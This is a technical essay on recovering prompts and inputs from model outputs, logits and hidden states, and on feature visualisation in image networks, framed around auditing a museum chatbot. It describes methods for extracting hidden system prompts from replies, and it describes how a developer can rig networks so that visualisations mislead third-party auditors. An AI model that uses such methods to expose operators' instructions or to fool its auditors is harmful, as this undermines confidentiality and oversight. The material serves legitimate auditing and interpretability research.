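$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x)$$

If another language model supplies $p(x)$, the second term is a fluency penalty, with log-probabilities summed over the prompt rather than averaged. A weight $\lambda$ above one makes the prior more selective, and a weight below one makes it flatter. A completely flat prior gives every string of the chosen length the same probability, which is equivalent to searching without a regularizer. Leaving out the penalty therefore still assumes a prior, and a strange one, under which a museum visitor is as likely to type a given string of gibberish as a given question of the same length.

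An auditor can also introduce a preference without writing down a penalty. Melamed and colleagues did this by starting the search from GPT-4's guess, which brings in information from outside the target. Choosing when to stop an iterative method can have the same effect as a penalty, as Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025) explain in *EarlyStopping*.

The museum example shows how much the result depends on the prior. The table below uses invented log-probabilities for three prompts that might produce "The museum is closed on Sundays." One prior represents general web text, and the other represents questions visitors send to museums. Each total is the log-likelihood plus the log-probability under one of these priors, with $\lambda = 1$.

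| Prompt | Log-likelihood of target | Prior: web text | Total | Prior: museum visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notice}} Sundays shut =museum ofthe | −0.2 | −95 | −95.2 | −110 | −110.2 |
| Repeat: "The museum is closed on Sundays." | −0.1 | −27 | −27.1 | −38 | −38.1 |
| Can I bring my kids this weekend? | −3.5 | −26 | −29.5 | −18 | −21.5 |

Both priors get rid of the gibberish. With the web-text prior, the search returns the instruction to repeat the sentence, and the auditor learns that the assistant can copy. With the visitors' prior, it returns the question about the weekend, and the auditor has found a plausible fault. The assistant and the target are the same in both searches, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Both results are readable, so an auditor could not tell from their wording that the web-text prior was the wrong one to use.

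A regularizer supplies information that the data lack, and the answer is only as reliable as that information. Reporting a recovered prompt without its regularizer omits part of what determined the prompt.

Even the right prior leaves something out. The term $p(y)$, which dropped out of the maximisation, is

$$p(y) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

If the prior is the distribution $D$ of inputs that the model receives, this sum is the average of $P(y \mid x)$ over those inputs. For a target of one string, that average is the measure of disposition from the beginning of the report. The maximisation finds the largest term in the sum and ignores the rest. Sampling prompts in proportion to $p(x \mid y)$, instead of keeping only the best one, would reveal more of the other questions that lead to the false reply.

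### Where the analogy weakens

Bayes' rule applies to prompts as well as to X-ray images, so the link between penalties and priors also holds for prompt search. Much of the rest of the theory relies on assumptions that prompt search doesn't meet.

One difference is that prompts are discrete. Tikhonov's penalty depends on an object's size, and no obvious measure of a prompt's size indicates how plausible the prompt is. An auditor could add up the squared entries of its embeddings, but a small total would not make anyone more likely to type it. Singular values computed for tiny changes around one soft prompt would also be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token, which is a much larger change.

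Language models are also nonlinear. In a linear problem, anyone who has one solution can get all the others by adding the objects that $A$ maps to zero, so the differences that the data can't detect form a computable set. The prompts that produce a given output have no such structure, and finding a thousand of them may not reveal what the next one looks like. Melnyk and Neumayer use the example of converting a grey photograph to pure black and white, which is closer to greedy decoding than a CT scan is. Each pixel becomes white if its brightness is at least one half and black otherwise, and the original shades can't be recovered. Greedy decoding similarly discards how far each chosen token was ahead of the alternatives.

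Nonlinearity affects the search as well as the set of answers. Tikhonov's formula has a single lowest point that any competent algorithm will reach, so the answer depends only on the data and the penalty. A prompt search can stop at many places. *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs* (Weber, 2021) describes an extreme case in image classifiers, where gradient descent from a random image often finds an input that has the desired label but looks almost identical to the starting image. Such an answer mostly reflects where the search began. An auditor who wants to know what the regularizer contributed therefore has to vary the starting point and the algorithm too.

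A target the auditor has chosen also contains no measurement noise, which removes one source of error but makes the penalty's weight harder to set. *Learning Regularization Parameters of Inverse Problems via Deep Neural Networks* (Maboudi Afkham, Chung and Chung, 2021) describes choosing the weight as delicate and computationally demanding, especially in large nonlinear problems. A common rule for noisy data is to fit them only as closely as the noise level justifies. With no noise, that rule requires a perfect fit, which countless prompts can achieve under greedy decoding but almost none can under sampling. An auditor would do better to set a minimum probability for the target in advance, say one half, and then look for the prompt with the highest prior probability among those that meet it. The threshold is still a choice, but its meaning is clear and other people can dispute it.

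The biggest difference between a CT scan and an auditor's search is that the scan is of a real patient. Someone can in principle check the reconstruction against the patient's body, and the theory measures success by the distance between them. When an auditor makes up a target reply, the model may never have given it and nobody may have typed a prompt for it, so the recovered prompt can't be accurate or inaccurate in that sense. At best, it is the prompt most likely to have led to the reply if the model had given it. This is useful to the auditor only if the prior resembles the inputs that the model will receive in use.

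## When does an output contain enough information to recover the real input?

When a visitor complains that the museum's assistant gave her a false closing day, the assistant was answering a real question, and an investigator's guess at that question is either right or wrong. Recovering the question depends mainly on how much of the model's output someone kept. The visitor may have only one sentence. A developer may have many replies to the same hidden instructions, the probabilities the model gave to every possible next token, or the vectors inside the network.

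Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so a ten-token prompt can contain up to 156 bits. One token of output text provides at most 15.6 bits about the prompt, and usually far fewer, because most output tokens are easy to predict. The next-token probabilities behind that token can provide much more, since they are 50,000 numbers.

### One string of text

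Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, imagined a developer whose quiz model faces a public complaint. A user quotes an insulting reply but doesn't share the prompt, and the developer wants to find the prompt or show that none exists. Besides exact inversion, they defined an easier goal called weak inversion, which is to find any prompt $x'$ that makes the reply at least as probable as the real prompt $x$ does:

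$$P(y \mid x') \geq P(y \mid x)$$

Weak inversion is an elicitation search that succeeds when it finds an input scoring at least as well as the real prompt. If improving the score tended to bring the search closer to the real prompt, the developer could use weak inversion to achieve exact inversion.

To test this, they took 30 inoffensive exchanges from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with prompts of under 15 tokens. One of their searches, a genetic algorithm, improved a population of candidate prompts through random replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps. Another searched a space of sentence embeddings. The searches started from random text, from copies or paraphrases of the reply, or from the guesses of a model trained to predict prompts. After 200 minutes, the genetic algorithm that started from copies achieved weak inversion for 99% of the replies, but none of the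 searches recovered any of the real prompts.

Thirty exchanges is a small sample, and a method that recovers one prompt in ten would still recover none of the thirty about 4% of the time. The candidates' overlap with the real prompts is stronger evidence. When the genetic algorithm started from the trained model's guesses, its rate of weak inversion rose from 72% to 83%, but the overlap fell from 19 to 15 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares short runs of words. So the search moved away from the real prompts as its score improved. Most of the prompts that evolved from copies of the reply still contained it, surrounded by odd text that apparently got the model to repeat it.

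The trained model that supplied those guesses is an inverse model, which learns from many prompt–reply pairs to write the prompt from the reply. In Bayesian terms, it approximates $p(x \mid y)$, with its training prompts as the prior. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered 0% of prompts exactly when their inverse model saw only a sampled reply. Newer inverse models do better. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder to turn a reply into vectors, which the unmodified target model turns into a prompt. From one reply by the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight datasets. GPT-4o scored the recovered prompts 74 out of 100 on average, so many of the inexact ones were probably close in meaning.

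*PTP* trains an inverse model, which writes prompts backwards, mostly on text that the target model generates. For every token in the vocabulary, the target model writes a continuation of up to 256 tokens. *PTP* trains the inverse model from scratch on the reversed sequences, then fine-tunes it on 400 real prompts with their replies. It reports an exact-match rate of 65% for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B and 17% for Llama 2, but these can't be shares of whole prompts if its measures have their usual definitions. A perfectly recovered prompt has 100% token overlap, so average overlap can't be lower than the exact-match rate, yet it is 64% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. The exact-match figures probably count matching tokens, in which case they can't be compared with the 10.4%.

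An inverse model's success also depends on how closely its training prompts match the real ones. Skapars and colleagues trained inverse models to recover inputs of up to ten tokens from 25 tokens of output. A model trained and tested on children's stories recovered 29% of inputs exactly, and one trained and tested on Reddit posts recovered 15%. Models trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other recovered 9% to 10%. A model trained and tested on random tokens recovered 0.5%. Much of the models' success therefore comes from learning what people tend to write.

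### Many replies to one hidden prompt

Several replies to the same prompt narrow the possibilities, because their log-likelihoods add up:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid x)$$

Each reply increases the log-likelihood of the real prompt relative to a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between their distributions of replies. For the garbled twin of the star-formation prompt, whose divergence was 4.4, three replies would typically favour the original by a factor of about 500,000. For a close paraphrase with a divergence of 0.1, it would take about 46 replies to favour the original by a factor of 100. If a rival had exactly the same distribution as the original, no number of replies could distinguish them.

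Researchers mostly use this approach to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverse model called output2prompt that takes many replies as input. Its encoder processes each reply separately, and its decoder uses the combined results to write one prompt. Encoding 64 replies separately takes about a sixty-fourth of the memory needed to compare every token with every other token across all the replies.

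System prompts are long, and their meaning is easier to recover from replies than their exact wording. Ye and colleagues gave their method eight replies for each of 500 system prompts. It recovered two prompts exactly (0.4%), while output2prompt, another method, recovered none. GPT-4o rated how closely the recovered prompts matched the originals in meaning, giving Ye and colleagues' method 94 out of 100 and output2prompt 79.

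By pooling replies to different museum visitors, an auditor can learn about the system prompt, which the visitors' conversations share, but can learn little about what any one visitor typed.

### The full next-token distribution

Morris and colleagues showed that next-token probabilities retain information about earlier text. They replaced one word in each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's predictions at later points. Far from the change, the probabilities of the most likely tokens were almost the same, but those of unlikely tokens still differed in their final digits. Sampling a reply discards these differences. An inverse model that received all 32,000 log-probabilities for a single next token exactly recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 and 23% of prompts to its chat version.

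Two years later, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences) extended this to many output tokens. Storing 32,000 numbers for each would be impractical, but Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to compress them without loss. A model's last layer produces a hidden state $h$, a vector of $D$ numbers, and computes a score for each token $i$ by multiplying $h$ by a fixed vector $w_i$. The log-probability is this score minus a constant that is the same for every token:

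$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log Z$$

Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token $r$ removes the constant:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each difference is a linear equation in the $D$ entries of $h$, so $D$ independent differences determine $h$. In Llama 2 7B, $D$ is 4,096. An outsider who doesn't know the vectors $w_i$ can still recover $h$ up to a fixed linear transformation, which an inverse model can learn to account for.

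With 64 output tokens, PILS recovered 51% of held-out prompts to Llama 2's chat model exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. The rate was 60% on a separate set of coding prompts and 13% on prompts from a dataset of conversations with an assistant. With 32 output tokens, PILS recovered 33% of the held-out prompts to Llama 3's instruction-tuned model. Later output tokens help partly because models tend to echo their prompts, and a word from the prompt may not influence the reply until several tokens into it. Nazir and colleagues found system prompts much harder to recover, and an inverse model trained on one target model worked poorly on others.

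### SODA: searching with the probabilities

An investigator who has the model's weights can search for the prompt instead of training an inverse model. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars et al.) introduces a search algorithm called SODA (sparse one-hot discrete Adam). In its main setting, the investigator has the logits for one output token, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The loss is the distance between these logits and the ones a candidate prompt produces. The real prompt gives a loss of zero, and a wrong prompt would have to match about 50,000 numbers to do the same.

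Like PGD and GBDA, SODA relaxes the one-hot vectors into mixtures of tokens. For each position $i$ it keeps a vector $z_i$ with one entry per vocabulary token and converts it to weights:

$$\hat{h}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i / \tau)$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.05, a token whose entry is 0.1 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight. All entries start at zero, so every token has equal weight at first. Adam, a standard optimiser that uses running averages of the gradient and of its square, updates the entries.

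After each step, SODA multiplies every entry by a decay factor (0.9 for the smallest model), which pulls the mixture back towards equal weights. A token that the gradient stops favouring loses about two thirds of its lead in ten steps.

Every 50 steps, SODA resets Adam's running averages to zero, which lets the search change direction. SODA also omits Adam's usual correction for new averages, so its updates are larger. With the smallest model's settings and a steady gradient, they are between 1.4 and 3 times the size of ordinary Adam's. Every 1,500 steps, SODA restarts the search by replacing all the entries with small random numbers.

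The mixtures might never settle on single tokens, so at every step SODA takes the token with the largest entry at each position, runs the model on that text, and stops if the loss is zero up to numerical error. The search can therefore succeed as soon as the right token has the largest entry at each position.

The main tests used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and 10,000 inputs of one to ten random tokens. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly within 100,000 steps. The rate fell to 20% without decay, to 44% without resets, and to 46% with Adam's usual correction restored. When Skapars and colleagues removed all three changes and kept only the mixtures, SODA recovered 23%, no better than the 25% recovered by a search over embeddings. On the same task, PEZ recovered 14%, GCG 12% and a trained inverse model 4%.

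SODA recovers short inputs much more reliably than long ones. Within 10,000 steps, it recovered every random input of up to three tokens, 98% of those with four and 95% of those with five. With 100 starting points in parallel, it recovered some story sentences of up to 17 tokens. But in a test on realistic messages of 15 to 24 tokens containing personal details, it recovered no message exactly and less than 1% of the private tokens.

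Model size had less effect. In experiments on models with up to three billion parameters, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, was easier to invert than a Qwen model a third of its size. Larger models still needed more computing time for the same number of steps.

Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens, with a recovery rate of 88% for Reddit posts and 96% for stories like those in the model's training data. The search did not favor natural text in these runs, so the advantage must come from how the model responds to it. Skapars and colleagues suggest that the logits contain more information about text the model learned to predict. Adding a fluency penalty raised the rate on stories by only 2.4 percentage points and lowered it on random tokens by 4.2 points. That fits the theory of inverse problems, in which a prior has little effect when the data nearly determine the answer.

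When SODA had only 25 tokens of output text and no logits, its success rate on random inputs fell from 79.5% to 3.6%. With text alone, many wrong prompts also reach a loss of zero. The table shows, for random inputs of up to three tokens, how often an apparent success was the wrong prompt.

| Output tokens seen | Wrong prompts, text only | Wrong prompts, text and each top token's logit |
|---|---|---|
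| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 2 | 96% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | 0% |
| 5 | 79% | 0% |
| 10 | 49% | 0% |
| 25 | 15% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

Three output tokens contain enough bits, in principle, to identify three input tokens. In practice, 92% of the inputs that matched the output were not the real input, because many inputs lead to the same few common outputs. One logit per token removed the ambiguity once there were two tokens.

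### Internal activations

A model's hidden states contain enough information to identify the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a standard transformer language model is trained from random initial weights, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability 1.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a transformer make this function real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making the last position attend to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have probability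 zero of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and the proof shows that gradient descent can't concentrate them there. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They compared about five billion pairs of real prompts in several models and found none, even in models with heavily rounded weights.

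The SIPIT algorithm needs the hidden states at every position of the prompt, not just the last. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then does the same for the second token given the first, and so on. The maximum number of attempts is the prompt's length times the vocabulary size, whereas searching all prompts of that length could take the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds each.

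*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower search that optimises a continuous vector before choosing each token. It recovered 67% of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it ran twice as many steps and checked five times as many candidate tokens. A wrong token leaves a mismatch with the recorded states, and by the end of a prompt this mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. The investigator can therefore recognise a failure without knowing the real prompt.

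The theorem also helps explain the failures in the other settings. PILS's equations recover the last hidden state from the next-token probabilities, so in exact arithmetic those probabilities also determine the prompt. When PILS or SODA fails to recover a prompt from these probabilities, a better algorithm might succeed, because only rounding removes any of the information needed. If the investigator has only a short text, it may not contain enough information to determine the prompt.

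### An auditor with one worrying sentence

"The museum is closed on Sundays." is about seven tokens long. In SODA's text-only tests with outputs of about this length, between half and four fifths of the matching inputs it found were not the real ones, even though the real inputs had at most three tokens and the search was given their length. A visitor's question is longer, so far more inputs could produce the same reply. The text-only loss also assumes greedy decoding. If the service sampled its reply and at any step chose a token that wasn't the most likely one, the visitor's real question would have a loss above zero and SODA would reject it.

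Finding some prompt that produces the sentence doesn't show that the complaint is genuine either, because a forged quotation could pass the same test. GCG made chat models produce many of Cherepanova and Zou's Wikipedia sentences, although nobody had claimed that the models wrote them.

A failed search is useful only if the search rarely fails on real inputs. Skapars and colleagues note that, given the logits, SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, and conclude that after a failed search of that length, a developer can be 90% confident that no four-token input led to the output. But the right confidence also depends on what the developer believed before the search. By Bayes' rule, a developer who started with even odds that such an input exists should lower the probability to 9%, while one who started at 90% should lower it to 47%. With text alone, SODA usually fails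 on real inputs too, so a failed search should barely change the developer's estimate.

The auditor's best step is to look for more data. The rest of the reply would help, and even one logit per token would help much more. The possibility of recovery also affects what operators may keep, because a museum that deletes visitors' questions for privacy but stores the logits or hidden states may still be storing the questions in recoverable form.

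If the auditor has only the sentence, an inverse model trained on visitors' questions can suggest questions the visitor might have asked. It will probably get the wording wrong, but the auditor can ask the assistant each suggested question a few hundred times and count how often the false reply appears. That count measures a fault in the assistant even if the visitor never asked the question.

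## What did inverting image networks show about the choice of regularizer?

An inverse model trained on visitors' questions produces readable guesses because its training supplies a prior. People who inverted image networks had tried many priors and penalties years earlier, and some tested whether the readable results revealed anything true about the network.

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and assigns a probability to each of its classes, such as "candle" or "jay". Class inversion searches for an image that makes a chosen class as probable as possible, so the class is the target output. Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates one unit inside the network, such as a neuron or a channel. Representation inversion searches for an image that reproduces, as closely as possible, the activations that another image caused in some layer.

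Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent works on them directly. Starting from random noise, it soon produces an image that a modern network classifies with confidence but that still looks like noise to a person. Images have no tokens, so the awkwardness of swapping tokens can't be the whole reason searches return unreadable inputs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the high-frequency artifacts in such images to those in adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter a network's answer.

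### Smoothness and robustness

The earliest remedies penalised pixels. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, describe the two penalties that Google's DeepDream used in 2015. One is the squared pixel norm $\|x\|^2$, which is Tikhonov's penalty again. The other is total variation, which grows when neighbouring pixels differ:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{(a,b)} \Big( \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+a,\,j+b} - x_{i,j})^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

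Here $(a,b)$ runs over the steps to the next pixel across, down and diagonally. The pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same norm, but the total variation along the row is about 1.7 for the first and 1 for the second, so the penalty favours smooth patches over speckle. Its weight is hard to set because a small weight leaves noise and a large one blurs the picture.

Transformation robustness works differently. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or crops the image at random, so the search in effect minimises an average over transformations $T$:

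$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[L(f(T(x)),\, y)\big]$$

A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel scores poorly on this average. *Plug-In Inversion* combines random shifts with a search that starts on a small, coarse central patch and gradually enlarges it. It also randomly changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel. These colour changes make the image's colours less natural, but they bring out more recognisable content and make the search much less sensitive to the weight on total variation. So a regularizer can make an image readable without resembling a prior over natural images. The average also brings the search slightly closer to measuring a disposition, although it covers only altered copies of one image.

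Ghiasi and colleagues inverted every class of two networks and asked other networks to classify the results. For a vision transformer, the other networks recognised 77% of their images, against 35% of those made with DeepDream's penalties. The same settings gave no gain on ResMLP, a network with a different architecture, where the figures were 49% and 51%. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) still uses both older techniques, total variation and random transformations, to visualise features of image-generating diffusion models.

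### Borrowing from real images

DeepInversion, published in 2020, takes its prior from the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean $\hat\mu_k$ and variance $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of layer $k$'s activations on the training images. DeepInversion generates a batch of images together and penalises any mismatch with the stored values:

$$R_{feat}(x) = \sum_k \Big( \|\mu_k(x) - \hat\mu_k\|_2 + \|\sigma_k^2(x) - \hat\sigma_k^2\|_2 \Big)$$

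The search thus gets information about real images without seeing any. Networks that lack these layers, including standard vision transformers, need another method.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) checked DeepInversion's images with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to descriptions. The inspected networks put 100% of the images in the intended class. CLIP recognised 30% of those made from a ResNet-50 and 10% of those made from a DenseNet, compared with 69% and 71% of real photographs. The inspected network's confidence is therefore a poor guide to what an image shows.

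VITAL gives the search much more help by matching the whole distribution of activations in several layers to the activations that real reference images cause. CLIP recognised 67% of the resulting ResNet-50 images and 59% of the DenseNet ones, and 58 human participants also found VITAL's images clearer than those of earlier methods. But to visualise a dog class, VITAL uses photographs from that class as references, so a recognisable dog in the result is weak evidence that the network has learned what dogs look like. The picture can still show which aspects of the photographs the network's layers retain.

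A learned image generator is an even stronger prior. The search varies the generator's input instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. Görgün and colleagues object that nobody can then tell which parts of the picture come from the inspected network and which come from the generator. Even an untrained generator affects the picture. Weber notes that the structure of a convolutional network with random weights can act as a powerful regularizer for images.

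### Does the picture show the network or the prior?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same objection to penalties. A penalty acts as a prior, so the picture reflects the penalty as well as the feature. They steered a diffusion model towards images that both activated one feature and matched a fixed text prompt according to CLIP. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the prompt rose from about 4 to 41, and the content changed greatly. Someone who saw only the last image could easily think the feature responds to content that came from the prompt.

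Zhou and colleagues' preferred method drops the text prompt and samples from a diffusion prior weighted by the activation. Human raters rated the clarity of its images for 100 features at 2.9 on a four-point scale, against 1.9 for each of two rival methods. They concede that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that affect the model. This is a serious drawback for an auditor, because if a network misclassifies any photograph with a small checkerboard in one corner, a prior that favours ordinary photographs will tend to remove the checkerboard.

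Testing whether a picture helps people predict what the network will do is a better check of its accuracy than ratings of clarity, which can't settle the question. Researchers in Tübingen ran several such tests between 2020 and 2023. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs from a standard dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

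*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that synthetic images helped people predict what activates a unit slightly, but only about as much as photographs did. Defenders of feature visualisation could expect synthetic images to do better, because photographs contain accidental correlations. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might isolate the cause. The experiment covered one of two patches in a photograph and asked participants which version would activate the unit more. They scored 60% with no reference images and about 67% with either synthetic or natural ones.

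*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later covered nine networks, and photographs beat synthetic images on all of them. For two networks, the researchers also made the choice slightly harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. People had learned something about the most extreme inputs that barely applied to inputs with high but less extreme activation.

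All these tests used questions about photographs, which may favour photographs as references. The results also depend on what viewers can use, as well as on what an image contains. An auditor still has to make the same kind of prediction, using the input the search returned to predict how the model will respond to inputs people will send.

### How a visualisation can mislead

A network's owner can also make its visualisations misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation showed a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy, and used its output to pass on a feather unit's signal for photographs and a doughnut unit's signal for everything else. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy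 on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The method works because a search that starts from noise never has to pass through anything like a photograph. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning can have a similar effect without added components, and proposed a defence.

Even an ordinary network can have a milder version of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared a classifier's activations for visualisations of a class with its activations for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more alike only near the output. The synthetic images, like the garbled counterparts of natural prompts, led to a similar result through partly different processing.

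Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any visualisation of this kind can guarantee. Suppose an auditor knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, $f_{max}$ and $f_{min}$, and the images that cause them. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

By the theorem, no rule for reading visualisations has a better guarantee, even if the auditor knows the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule's error on some image is at least this large.

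This is a worst-case result, and Borowski's participants scored well above chance, so visualisations of real networks are often informative. An outside auditor has less reason to assume a typical case, because the developer may have deliberately made the visualisations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations are unreliable for third-party audits, and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

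### Some networks need almost no regularizer

All these methods add something to the search. A different line of work changed the network instead. Adversarial training chooses weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst small change $\delta$ to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one ResNet-50 adversarially and another in the standard way. They then altered one photograph, without a regularizer, until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of a second photograph. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used the standard network, but it came to resemble the second when they used the adversarially trained one. The method also worked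 on the adversarially trained network for kinds of objects absent from its training data.

This seems to be because adversarial training removes many of the shortcuts. A small change to the pixels could bring the standard network's activations close to the target, but the robust network required a much larger change than any used in its training. The search therefore had to alter what the picture showed, and the robust network's weights in effect supplied the prior that had previously been built into the search.

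Model metamers test this more widely. A metamer is an input that differs from a natural image or sound but causes nearly the same activations at some stage of a model. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated metamers from noise and asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people did almost no better than chance on metamers from the last stages, although the networks still recognised them. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Adding a total variation penalty to the search on a standard network also helped, but less than adversarial training.

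Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. The correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Some feature of the training procedure affects how recognizable the metamers are, but nobody has isolated it.

Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did, which suggests that what people can't recognise in them is largely specific to each network. Two later papers support this. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports recognisable late-stage metamers from searches that had to satisfy several networks at once. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 networks from 15 architecture families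 to predict brain responses to photographs. They then searched for images that preserved one family's predictions. From the same starting noise, different families gave visibly different images. The error in predicted responses averaged 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in the others, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs.

However, the same network can have both readable and unreadable metamers, and the search method affects which kind turns up. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that a network treats as equivalent to a given photograph. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers found by gradient descent.

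If the same search produces a readable input from one model and noise from another, an auditor therefore can't conclude that only the first has the behaviour. The difference may come from how the models were trained. A reference model should share the suspect model's architecture and training method as far as possible, so that a difference in readability is less likely to come from either. Requiring an input to work on several unrelated models would make the input easier to read, but could also discard a fault that only the suspect model has.

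## Does penalising unnatural text make the result informative?

The text counterpart of total variation is the fluency penalty, which lowers a prompt's score when its tokens are improbable under a language model. If $f(x)$ is the score the search is trying to raise, such as the log-likelihood of the target output, the penalised search maximises

$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\big)$$

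Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $p$ comes from a language model, often the one under audit. The sum divided by $n$ is the prompt's average negative log-probability, or cross-entropy. A lower value means more fluent text. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy.

Dividing by $n$ makes the penalty weaker than Bayes' rule requires, unless $\lambda$ is raised to $n$ so that the log-likelihood and the prior's log-probability have equal weight. In the museum example, the prior based on visitors' questions led to "Can I bring my kids this weekend?" instead of the instruction to repeat the target sentence. Suppose the question has eight tokens and the instruction ten. Their cross-entropies under that prior are then 2.25 and 3.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the question scores −5.75 and the instruction −3.9, so the search returns the instruction even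 though the prior is the right one. With $\lambda = 3$, the scores are −10.25 and −11.5, so the search returns the question.

### One search for many weights

A good weight for the penalty is hard to choose in advance, because it depends on the target and on how much odd text the auditor will accept. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) avoids the choice with evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which searches with many weights at once.

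EPO starts with eight prompts of twelve random tokens, one for each of eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. In each round it computes gradients as GCG does, shortlists 512 tokens for each position, and makes 32 copies of each prompt, swapping one token in each copy. It then scores all 256 copies under each weight and keeps the best one for that weight, so the same copy can be kept for several weights. With a single prompt and a penalty weight of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

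The search still gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO picks a weight at random and keeps only the best prompt for that weight. Ten rounds later, the prompts are usually better than before at every level of fluency. After 300 rounds, the auditor gets a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both score and fluency.

In one of their searches, Thompson and colleagues tried to make Pythia-12B predict the single token "dog" next. The score was the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. The table shows this difference as a ratio of probabilities.

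| Prompt | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 0.2 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 2.6 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 26 | 208 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 97 | 6,718 |

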